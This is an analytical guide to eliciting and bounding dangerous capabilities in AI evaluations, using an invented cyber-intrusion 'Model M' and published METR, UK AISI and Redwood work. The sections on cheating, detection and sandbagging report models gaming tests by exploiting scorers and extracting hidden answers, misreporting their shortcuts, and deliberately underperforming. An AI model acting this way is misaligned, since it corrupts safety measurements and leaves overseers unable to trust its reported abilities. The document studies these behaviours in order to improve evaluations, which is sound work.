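At first, some agents improved faster than this, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. Later, all the agents improved more slowly, and starting new attempts would have helped more than continuing. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may settle on an approach early and then find it increasingly hard to abandon.

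On one packing problem, the change came at 38 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. The study's ratings imply that the three sessions would win about 82% of comparisons with the single session and 89% with the ten. The study's rule is to divide the budget by 38 million and round down, which gives two sessions, though three is the nearest whole number. The point of change varied from task to task, so evaluators can't simply reuse the 38 million figure, but they can try two or three ways of splitting a budget on the practice tasks before choosing one.

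### Choosing a budget

The threat model determines how much an attacker can spend. Testing well beyond that amount is still worthwhile, because evaluators can then use the curve of score against tokens to see what the same money would achieve as tokens get cheaper. If an attacker can spend $50 per attempt and tokens cost $5 per million, evaluators should read the curve at 10 million tokens. When the price halves, they can read it at 20 million without running the test again. On tasks where each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, each halving of the price raises the score the attacker can reach by that number, even though the model hasn't changed. Beyond the largest budget tested, evaluators have to project the curve, which is less reliable.

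Large token budgets aren't always expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, testing M on 40 tasks five times each would cost about $2,000. Longer tasks cost more, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Irregular has proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, few runs succeed and each success is expensive. With a very large one, much of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. The following numbers are invented:

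| Tokens allowed per attempt | Cost of 100 attempts | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $200 | 2 | $100 |
| 10 million | $800 | 16 | $50 |
| 50 million | $3,000 | 30 | $100 |

UK AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, here 10 million tokens, to avoid wasting money. That is a good estimate of what a criminal would spend if he doesn't care which companies he breaks into. But if the 14 extra successes at 50 million come from tasks that need more than 10 million tokens, no number of shorter attempts would achieve them. An attacker targeting one of those networks specifically would need the larger budget, and so would an evaluator testing whether M could help him.

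Evaluators can save money on repeated runs instead. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores, though the savings are smaller when few runs are planned. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Dangerous-capability tests need that precaution because an attacker who can try hundreds of times may need only one success.

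The criminal group in the Model M example has a budget of 100 million tokens per network. M's score of 18 comes from splitting that budget into five attempts of 20 million, but the group could also make one attempt of 100 million, or ten of 10 million. Since 18 is close to the threshold of 20, the evaluators should also test those splits before they report that M is below the threshold.

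## Which failures to repair, which successes to count and when to stop

When evaluators first run Model M on intrusion tasks, many runs will fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking. M might wait for permission from a user who doesn't exist, or the scoring program might reject a correct password because of a stray space. Evaluators fix these faults and rerun the tasks, and each repair can raise the score. They need rules for these repairs, because a team could otherwise stop early to keep the score low or continue repairing to raise it.

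### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines divide the work into six stages:

1. The evaluators give the model basic preparation: enough fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, and the best agent software available. It should be no worse at these basics than the previous generation of models.
2. They run it on a development set, which consists of practice tasks that don't count towards the result. They look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat.
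3. They run it on the test set and repair only certain kinds of failure.
4. They look for warning signs that the result is misleading.
5. They try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4 at the time, to see whether its score is about what they would expect.
6. They write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

The second and third stages depend on sorting failures into three types. The examples here apply METR's descriptions to M:

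| Type | Defining feature | Example | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on nearly any task | M does half the intrusion and suggests that the user finish it | Repair it |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | M misunderstands how the target's encryption works | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The fix for one task may cause trouble on others | M abandons a promising attack too soon, but wastes its budget on hopeless ones if told to persist | Repair it, or fix it in practice and leave what remains |

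METR takes it as a sign that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no expert knowledge can spot and correct it, or if it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, if M always underestimates how many tokens an attack will take, a standing reminder might correct the error. But if M guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, METR counts the failure as real.

Some failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. In METR's February 2026 comparison of agent programs, one task limited how often the agent could query a function. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results. The mistake is easy to spot and it recurred, so it looks spurious. But a warning about it would help mainly on tasks with limited queries, so it also looks like a real failure. Whether a failure is spurious can also depend on which fixes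 the baseline permits.

METR allows evaluators to repair a spurious failure on the test set in three ways. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the fault by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The last option is risky because a model that refused at the first step of an intrusion task would get credit for an intrusion it never attempted. It makes sense when the fault occurred after the model had finished the work. For example, in the February comparison, METR's scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored them.

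An outsider can check these decisions by reading the records of the test runs. METR asks for a written explanation of every failure. If a real failure or trade-off had already appeared in practice, the evaluators should have tried to fix it then, unless it ranked below the five biggest causes of failure.

### Warning signs

A model that fails easy tasks may need better elicitation, and one that sometimes solves very hard tasks may be guessing. METR would also be suspicious of scores such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one ten-point task. Such scores might mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the test, the evaluators may have tailored the set-up too closely to the practice tasks. They can check by testing a less tailored version.

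METR also treats it as evidence of gaming if the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or rerun some runs. This protects against a developer who wants a low score, but rerunning failures can also make a score too high. In the test where M solved 18 of the 40 tasks, it failed 22. Suppose the evaluators suspect a bug and rerun all 22, and M has a 20% chance of solving each on a fresh run. M will solve about four more on average, which is enough to pass the threshold of 20 even if there was no bug. The evaluators should therefore rerun every task the bug could have affected, including those M solved, and use the new results for all of them.

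If a well-understood reference model scores far below expectations, something is probably wrong with the tools or the tasks. METR also suggests trying the evaluation procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the evaluators can recover its full ability.

In the final declaration, evaluators only have to say that they know of no approach that would predictably help a great deal within a week. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that does.

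METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

### How METR's practice has changed

In a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR left spurious failures in its main result and measured their effect separately. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven faulty tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others assumed the agent had something it didn't have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

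METR called this procedure "highly biased", because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. It also found that leaving out the same tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faults hadn't put the newer model at a disadvantage relative to GPT-5. Publishing both figures is better than repairing the failures without saying so, because readers can see how much the estimate depends on the repairs.

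METR also relied on OpenAI for part of what its guidelines had asked evaluators to declare. OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance. OpenAI is well placed to know this, but it has an interest in the result, and METR didn't independently verify the statement.

In January, METR (2026) also expanded the test set from 170 to 228 tasks and expected to make further changes to keep up with improving models.

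### Comparing set-ups without fooling yourself

METR's guidelines are mostly about failures in individual runs, whereas UK AISI's July 2025 protocol is about comparing whole set-ups. UK AISI treats elicitation as an experiment. Its researchers choose a starting set-up to compare others with, decide what kind of analysis to do and run a small pilot. They keep test material out of the data they use for tuning. They also report techniques that didn't work, so colleagues don't waste time on them. The two approaches work well together because reading failed runs suggests what to change and an experiment shows whether the change helped.

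The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends preregistration in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This means writing down and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before anyone starts work with the model. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for preregistration and for reporting the results.

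Drawing on UK AISI's work, the Network also suggests splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things by hand.
- A tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is complete.

The Network wrote this guidance mainly for tests simpler than network intrusion, and describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. They would work badly for M because only 8 to 12 of its 40 tasks would remain for the final test. On ten tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily score anywhere from 3 to 6. M's evaluators should tune on other intrusion tasks and keep all 40 for the final test.

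Without separate sets, the best score will be inflated. Suppose the evaluators try 20 set-ups on the 40 test tasks, and every set-up has a 45% chance of solving each task. The average score will be 18, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.1 tasks

The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning set-up will score about 24. That is well over the threshold of 20, although the set-up is no better than the others. Even the best of five would score about 22. The inflation is smaller if M solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, because chance has less effect. Evaluators can avoid the inflation by choosing the set-up on the tuning tasks and running only that one on the test tasks. They should also record how many set-ups they tried, so readers can judge how much luck the selection could have added.

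In an extreme example from its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR invented a composite agent that matched the best tested agent on each task, to find out how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours. METR warned that this figure was "significantly biased upward", because the composite used the result of whichever agent had been luckiest on each task. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent that did nearly as well with only one attempt per task.

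### When to stop

Evaluators can always try another prompt, so they need a rule for stopping. Here are four usable ones:

| Rule | Stop when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest causes | The evaluators have fixed all spurious failures in practice and addressed the five largest causes of failure, and new types keep emerging | Large gains from fixing the sixth cause |
| Small gains | Three rounds in a row each add less than 2 percentage points on the tuning tasks | Rare ideas that would help a lot |
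| Matched effort | The team has used as much skill, time and money as the attacker could | Many attackers who share what they learn |
| Another team | The evaluators doubt that another team could quickly and predictably raise the score | Improvements that nobody can predict |

METR proposed the first rule in its guidelines. If the evaluators run out of major causes before they reach five, they can stop. The rule is easy to check, but the count depends on how finely they divide the causes. "M keeps poor notes" could be one cause, or three if they separate lost passwords, forgotten plans and repeated steps.

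The rule about small gains needs a lot of data. On 40 tasks, 2 percentage points is less than one task, so chance could easily hide a gain of that size or produce one. The numbers in the rule are only examples, and a team with few tuning tasks would need a larger cut-off or more runs. The rule also assumes that improvements arrive steadily. If each new idea has a 2% chance of helping a great deal, a team that tries ten ideas has an 82% chance of finding nothing, and might conclude that M has reached its limit. But customers who try another 100 ideas after release would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that works.

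Matching the attacker's effort is the best-justified approach because it follows from the threat model. UK AISI points out that malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. But a team that matches one criminal group's effort hasn't matched the combined effort of a hundred groups that post their best prompts online.

The fourth rule comes from METR's companion protocol, and it works best if another team actually tries.

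Evaluators can combine the rules by treating matched effort as a sensible minimum and, if they have money left, continuing until the gains become small. They should choose their rule before they see any scores, though none of the rules would reveal sandbagging.

The decision to stop is easier if M passes the threshold. If its successes are genuine and occurred under permitted conditions, further elicitation can't undo them, so the evaluators already know that M needs stronger safeguards.

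If the confidence interval includes the threshold, evaluators following METR's protocol repeat the tasks until the whole interval is below it, or else treat the model as above the threshold. They have to correct for stopping early, because checking the result after every round makes a reassuring result more likely to occur by chance. More repetitions make the estimate for one set-up more precise, but they can't show whether a better set-up exists.

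### Memorised answers and lucky guesses

A success can be as misleading as a failure, for example if M has memorised the solution to a task. METR wants more specific evidence than an unusually high score before evaluators exclude a task for this reason. M might quote a published solution word for word, write a complete working attack straight away on a task that normally takes many rounds of testing, or score highly while showing that it doesn't understand what it is doing.

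Lucky guesses are easier to deal with, because evaluators can calculate how likely they are. If a task asks which of five machines an intruder has compromised, M has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If it gets five independent guesses and one correct answer is enough, the chance rises to 67%. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for something that M can't guess, such as a long random string stored on the compromised machine.

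Some successes come from bugs, as when the scoring program accepts a wrong answer. METR is stricter about discounting these than about discounting spurious failures, because a developer could lower its model's score by calling successes spurious. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if people who try it again find it significantly easier than before. Evaluators who follow these rules will tend to overestimate what a model can do, which is usually the safer error when deciding on safeguards.

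### Cheating and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The 2024 guidelines have no separate rule for a model that passes a task without solving it as intended. By June 2025, METR was seeing "increasingly clear examples" of this on its tasks. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it re-scored unambiguous cheating as failure. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which wouldn't have changed METR's conclusions.

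The same choice greatly changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

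METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol's other runs are a fair guide to those tasks |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks measure reliably | Cheating shows the ability that the task tests |

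METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first is probably too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps explain why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. The third figure is at least 24 times the first, whereas for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the ratio was only 1.4.

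Part of the problem is that the best models now solve most of METR's tasks, so the few long tasks strongly affect the results. METR (2026) had warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer, rather than on its own test. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

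How evaluators treat cheating could also decide the verdict on M. Suppose a review finds that M cheated in 5 of the 23 tasks it solved after fine-tuning. If the evaluators count those runs as failures, M solved 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%, below the threshold of half. If they leave those runs out, M solved 18 of 35, or 51%, above the threshold. The best solution is to block the shortcuts and rerun the five tasks, as Dan and colleagues did when a model copied its answers from GitHub. Evaluators should also make the rules clear, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

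### Finding the cheating

Evaluators can't correct for cheating they haven't noticed. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cyber tests. Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often.

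Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they didn't always report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either. UK AISI therefore uses another language model to search the records for cheating, and its staff manually review the records behind its published capability results. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but acknowledges that the automated search may miss some attempts.

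Broken tasks can make cheating worse. In one case, UK AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model kept looking for a way round it until it triggered a security alert. Rogero (2026) suggests in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Evaluators who check before the test that every task is solvable will therefore have fewer false failures to repair and probably fewer false successes to catch.

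### Whether rule-breaking shows the ability that matters

When M succeeds by breaking an evaluator's rules, whether the success should count depends on whether the same action would have worked against the real target. A criminal wouldn't follow those rules, so breaking them may not in itself be a reason to mark M down.

Suppose the rules put a supplier's computer off limits, and M breaks into the company through it. Real companies have suppliers, and a criminal would use this route, so M has shown an ability that matters to the threat model even though it broke the rules. The evaluators should count the success when they judge what the criminal group could do with M. If M instead reads the answer from the scoring program, it hasn't shown that it can break into the company, because a real network has no scoring program.

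The second shortcut may still show a dangerous ability. Getting into the scoring program can take real hacking skill, which matters to a developer who worries that M might break out of the systems meant to contain it. For a software task such as the ones Sol cheated on, the skill used to cheat is further from the skill the task is meant to measure. Extracting a hidden answer shows some skill at finding security flaws, but it wouldn't help a model do original research, where nobody has written down the answer.

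Evaluators can't use the cheating runs to measure how well M can break out of a test environment, because M's rate of cheating, like Astra's rate of unrequested attacks, measures a tendency rather than an ability. To measure the ability, they need separate tasks that tell M to break out, inside a second environment secure enough to hold it if it succeeds.

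## Reporting a lower bound and arguing for an upper bound

Once the evaluators have finished their repairs and stopped searching for better set-ups, they have to explain what Model M's score of 18 out of 40 tasks means. A lower bound is a level a model has reached in a test, and an upper bound is a level somebody claims it won't exceed under stated conditions. M's 18 successes are enough for a lower bound, but its 22 failures support an upper bound only if the evaluators add and defend further premises.

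### What successes and failures show

C(M, X; E), as defined earlier, is the best expected score that any permitted set-up would give. A score from one permitted set-up can exceed C only by luck, so it gives a lower bound on C. A failure shows only that the set-up tried didn't work.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) recount in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model new agent software, and it then exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The original 5% was a correct lower bound on what the model could do, but it was far too low as an upper bound.

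A lower bound is also limited to tasks like the ones tested. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but we can't assume it will do as well against real networks, which don't come from that set. M's result shows that it can break into networks like the ones in the test, but we need a further argument to conclude that it could break into a particular company's network.

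Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. But they accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk if they were better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. These claims are compatible once we state the baseline. Evaluators may be able to show what a particular kind of criminal is unlikely to get from M in the next six months, even though nobody can show what M would fail to do in every possible set-up.

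In their other paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list the premises that a claim of safety needs. For an existing model, there are three:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real harm.
3. The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, evaluators need to get more out of the model than attackers can. They have an advantage when they can fine-tune the model or use a version that doesn't refuse, and attackers can't. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, so the upper bound depends on the developer's security. If the worry is that the model might cause harm on its own, there is no attacker to compare against, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's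 true limit. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done that.

They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these premises, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Publishing the premises would be useful even if one opposes the halt, because a security expert can check "We assume that no criminal group can fine-tune M" more easily than "M is below the threshold".

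### Sampling error and elicitation error

A failed test can mislead because of sampling error, which is the effect of chance on a limited number of runs, or elicitation error, which is the effect of using a worse set-up than the baseline permits.

Statistics can deal with the first. Suppose M fails a task in 60 independent runs. If its chance of success on each run is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on M's success rate is about 4.9%. With 600 failures in a row, the limit would be about 0.5%.

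These limits apply only to the set-up that produced the runs, because p depends on the agent software. Another thousand runs of the GPT-4 Turbo test could have given a very precise estimate of about 5%, and the new software would still have raised the success rate to 71%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 60 runs are five attempts at each of 12 tasks, M may fail all five attempts at a task for the same reason. In the worst case, we learn no more from the 60 runs than we would from 12 about how M would do on other tasks of this kind, and the upper limit is 22%.

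For M's 18 of 40, or 45%, the 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 60%, or about 12 to 24 tasks, and the threshold of 20 is well inside it. This calculation treats the 40 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. If M kept solving 45%, the evaluators would need about 385 tasks before the top of the interval fell below 50%. If the policy's threshold refers only to these 40 tasks, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs, and the evaluators can reduce it by repeating the tasks.

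The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, recommends both proper elicitation and an analysis of statistical uncertainty. Evaluators who report only an interval have addressed only the statistical uncertainty. A narrow interval can even make things worse, because readers may trust a precise result from a poor set-up.

### Five arguments that the model would not do much better

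No formula gives the size of the elicitation error, so evaluators have to argue that it is small.

They might point out that the score has stopped rising as the model gets more tokens. This is reasonable evidence that a larger budget wouldn't raise the score with the same software, but not that different software or training wouldn't. For example, GPT-6 Astra's best score in ARC Prize's Standard harness was far below all its scores in the other program. In any case, M's score was still rising, from 15 tasks solved with 5 million tokens per attempt to 18 with 20 million.

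Another option is a safety margin, which means acting before the score reaches the threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for one: the developer may have under-elicited the model, it may want months of warning, and elicitation methods may improve later. But the right size is hard to choose. With a margin of four tasks, M would need stronger safeguards at 16 tasks solved instead of 20, so it would already need them. Four tasks is 10 percentage points, slightly more than the 8 points METR gained by improving GPT-4's agent software. But the gain from Naptime was 66 points, and a margin that large would put every model over a threshold of 50%, including one that solved nothing. A margin can therefore cover modest errors by a competent team but not the effects of bad software.

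Margins for early warning rely on a model showing some less dangerous ability before a more dangerous one, which gives the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the time between evaluations, or that both abilities may appear at once because they have a common cause. A better elicitation method could be such a cause, since it may improve both.

Evaluators could instead forecast a range for what more work would achieve. For example, they might predict with 90% confidence that a team with ten times their budget would get M to solve between 17 and 26 tasks. A cautious developer would act on the top of the range and treat M as over the threshold. People can check such forecasts later, which is an advantage over a fixed margin. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators have no track record in forecasting the abilities of future models, and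 that there may be too few generations of models to build one. It should be easier to build a record for existing models, because a developer can retest last year's model with this year's methods. If only 12 of 20 such forecasts contained the later score, the developer would know that its 90% ranges were much too narrow.

A second team might also try to beat the score. If it fails, the first team probably didn't miss anything obvious. But two teams that have read the same papers and use the same software will tend to miss the same things. Even two teams working independently will both miss a method 81% of the time if each has a 10% chance of finding it. The second team's failure is more convincing if it specialises in different methods and is paid for every task it adds to the score.

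Lastly, evaluators can test the model on an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If M couldn't list the machines on a network, we could be fairly confident that it couldn't take the network over. Small improvements in elicitation would matter less, because M would be so far from succeeding. In an invented biology example from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems would be strong evidence against expert ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for it, because answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

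This argument fails if the easier task isn't necessary. M might get into the network by a route that doesn't require a list of machines, or a criminal might make the list himself. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails every component of a task might learn what it lacks from material it reads while working.

A more practical problem is that strong models now pass the easy tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human scores to the results Google DeepMind published for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat human experts on three of six chemistry and biology tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. When a model passes such tests, evaluators can't use them to argue for an upper bound. The same is true of M, which already completes 18 full intrusions.

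### Substituting a stronger attacker or a worse-behaved model

Evaluators can also test M with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous as the attacker they are worried about. If the stand-in can't get M to do the tasks, the real attacker probably can't either. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls this stand-in a "bounding adversary" and distinguishes two uses of it.

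Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by using a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, in their place. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. The contractors aren't better than all the world's open-source programmers combined, but they can use any new method those programmers publish as soon as the terrorists can.

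The argument therefore depends on a comparison of labour and skill, and on the assumption that the model and its surroundings stay the same. An outsider can judge both without knowing how language models work. The comparison is harder to make for a government's hackers, because their abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that such hackers may not need the model, since they could often carry out the attack themselves. That is no reassurance if the model makes attacks much cheaper or makes new ones possible.

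M's evaluators matched the resources of the criminal group they had in mind, with similar software and the same five attempts of 20 million tokens. To argue for an upper bound, they need a team that is clearly stronger than the group. They could double the tokens, bring in specialists who know M well, and let programmers correct M during the intrusion. If M still solved fewer than 20 tasks, the developer would have a good case that the group couldn't reach the threshold. But M is already close to the threshold, so it would probably reach it with this extra help.

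Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, where its inputs could trigger behaviour that never appeared in the tests. This matters if the developer runs M on its own network and fears that M might attack the network without being asked to. The evaluators replace M with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

Arguing for an upper bound requires more assumptions than reporting a lower bound. If the evaluators only prompt a refusal-free version of the model, they need to list the ways it might underperform and explain why each is absent or unlikely. An aversion to causing harm would probably show up throughout the training that removes refusals, so that training would probably remove it too. But a model that sandbags only on a few important tests might go through the same training without ever showing this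 behavior.

Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging in this targeted way: the model is unable to think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as we would expect of an honest attempt. When it published this analysis, Redwood Research considered the models at the time too weak for targeted sandbagging. That is no longer a safe assumption, since Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back.

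If the evaluators can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, they can fine-tune the model and argue that this removes it. They then have to defend three claims:

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| A model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks | It holds back only on the most important task, which happens to be in the test set |
| Holding back leads to a worse score in training | The model is better than the people who demonstrate or grade the task, so they don't notice |
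| Training removes behaviour that leads to a worse score | There are too few examples, or the model holds back so rarely that training hardly affects it |

Even good demonstrations may suit people better than models. In tests on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. Training an agent to copy the humans might therefore make it perform worse.

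Password-locked models, which researchers have trained to hide a skill, can provide evidence for the third claim. But a model that hid a skill without being trained to hide it might do so differently. The method also works only for skills that somebody has already seen the model use, because the researchers need to know how much there is to recover.

A reader told that M is "below the threshold" needs to know which kind of upper bound the evaluators mean. An upper bound on what a criminal group could do with M's help doesn't apply to what M might do on the developer's own network.

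### Writing up Model M

M's score rose by three tasks, or 7.5 percentage points, when the budget for each attempt went from 5 million to 20 million tokens. On a logarithmic scale, that is 12.5 points for every tenfold increase:

7.5 ÷ log₁₀(4) ≈ 12.5

M needs two more tasks, or 5 points, to reach the threshold. If the trend continued, it would get there at

20 million × 10^(5/12.5) ≈ 50 million tokens per attempt

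This estimate is extremely fragile because it depends on only three tasks. The table shows what the estimate would have been if M had gained a different number of tasks between 5 million and 20 million tokens, with its score at 20 million fixed at 18.

| Tasks gained between 5 and 20 million tokens | Points per tenfold increase | Estimated tokens per attempt to reach 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 320 million |
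| 2 | 8 | 80 million |
| 3 (observed) | 12.5 | 50 million |
| 5 | 21 | 35 million |

The trend could also level off before the threshold, and the 18 could be a few tasks too high or too low. The evaluators therefore shouldn't present 50 million as a prediction, but the calculation does show that a slightly richer attacker may be able to reach the threshold. The evaluators can find out by running the test at 50 million tokens, which would cost at most $50,000 at the invented price of $5 per million.

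"Our evaluation found that M does not have threshold-level cyber capabilities" would be a poor sentence for the report. It generalizes from one set-up to all of them, and omits the interval and the rising curve.

A better version would be:

> "M solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%; 95% interval 31–60%) without refusals, fine-tuning or human help, with five attempts per task and 20 million tokens per attempt. The threshold is 20 tasks. We cannot rule out that M reaches it, because the interval includes the threshold and M's score was still rising with the token budget. We therefore recommend that the developer treat M as if it had reached the threshold."

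The report should also name the agent software. If the evaluators have tested M together with programmers, they need to include that result. In the earlier example, the programmers solved 24 tasks with M's help, which shows what a group with similar programmers can do.

Although 18 out of 40 isn't reassuring, a much lower score could be. Suppose M had solved only 4 tasks. The 95% interval would be 4% to 23%, far below the threshold of 50%. Even if its score rose at the same rate of 12.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, M would need about 32 billion tokens per attempt to reach 20 tasks. That would cost about $160,000, far more than a criminal group with $500 per network could afford. The evaluators would still have to consider better software and training, but those would have to add 16 tasks instead of two. If a stronger red team then failed as well, an upper bound for this group would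 be well supported.

### What published evaluations leave out

Most academic papers don't give readers enough information to judge whether a failure would carry over to another set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between 2022 and 2026, and could read the full text of about a quarter. Only 18.4% of those texts gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. In total, 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

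Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. They give a hypothetical example in which researchers find that a small, cheap model without tools or reasoning fails at diagnosis, then conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The researchers in this example treat a failure in one weak set-up as an upper bound on what language models in general can do.

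Researchers usually tested models that were behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in this analysis that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions. The audit therefore doesn't show that pessimistic results come from outdated models, but readers often can't check whether a particular result did because the test date is missing.

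Developers' own reports on their models, often called system cards or model cards, are more detailed but have similar gaps. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM is a standard for these reports. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and its authors consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, a developer should state:

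- which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test
- which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active
- how it elicited the model's performance, including limits on tokens and time
- the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty
- the results under other conditions, such as different tools or safeguards
- what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

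STREAM calls for results with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model whose released version did better on two tests than the version without safeguards. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. The standard covers only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could meet all the criteria with a bad evaluation, though readers would be able to see that it was bad.

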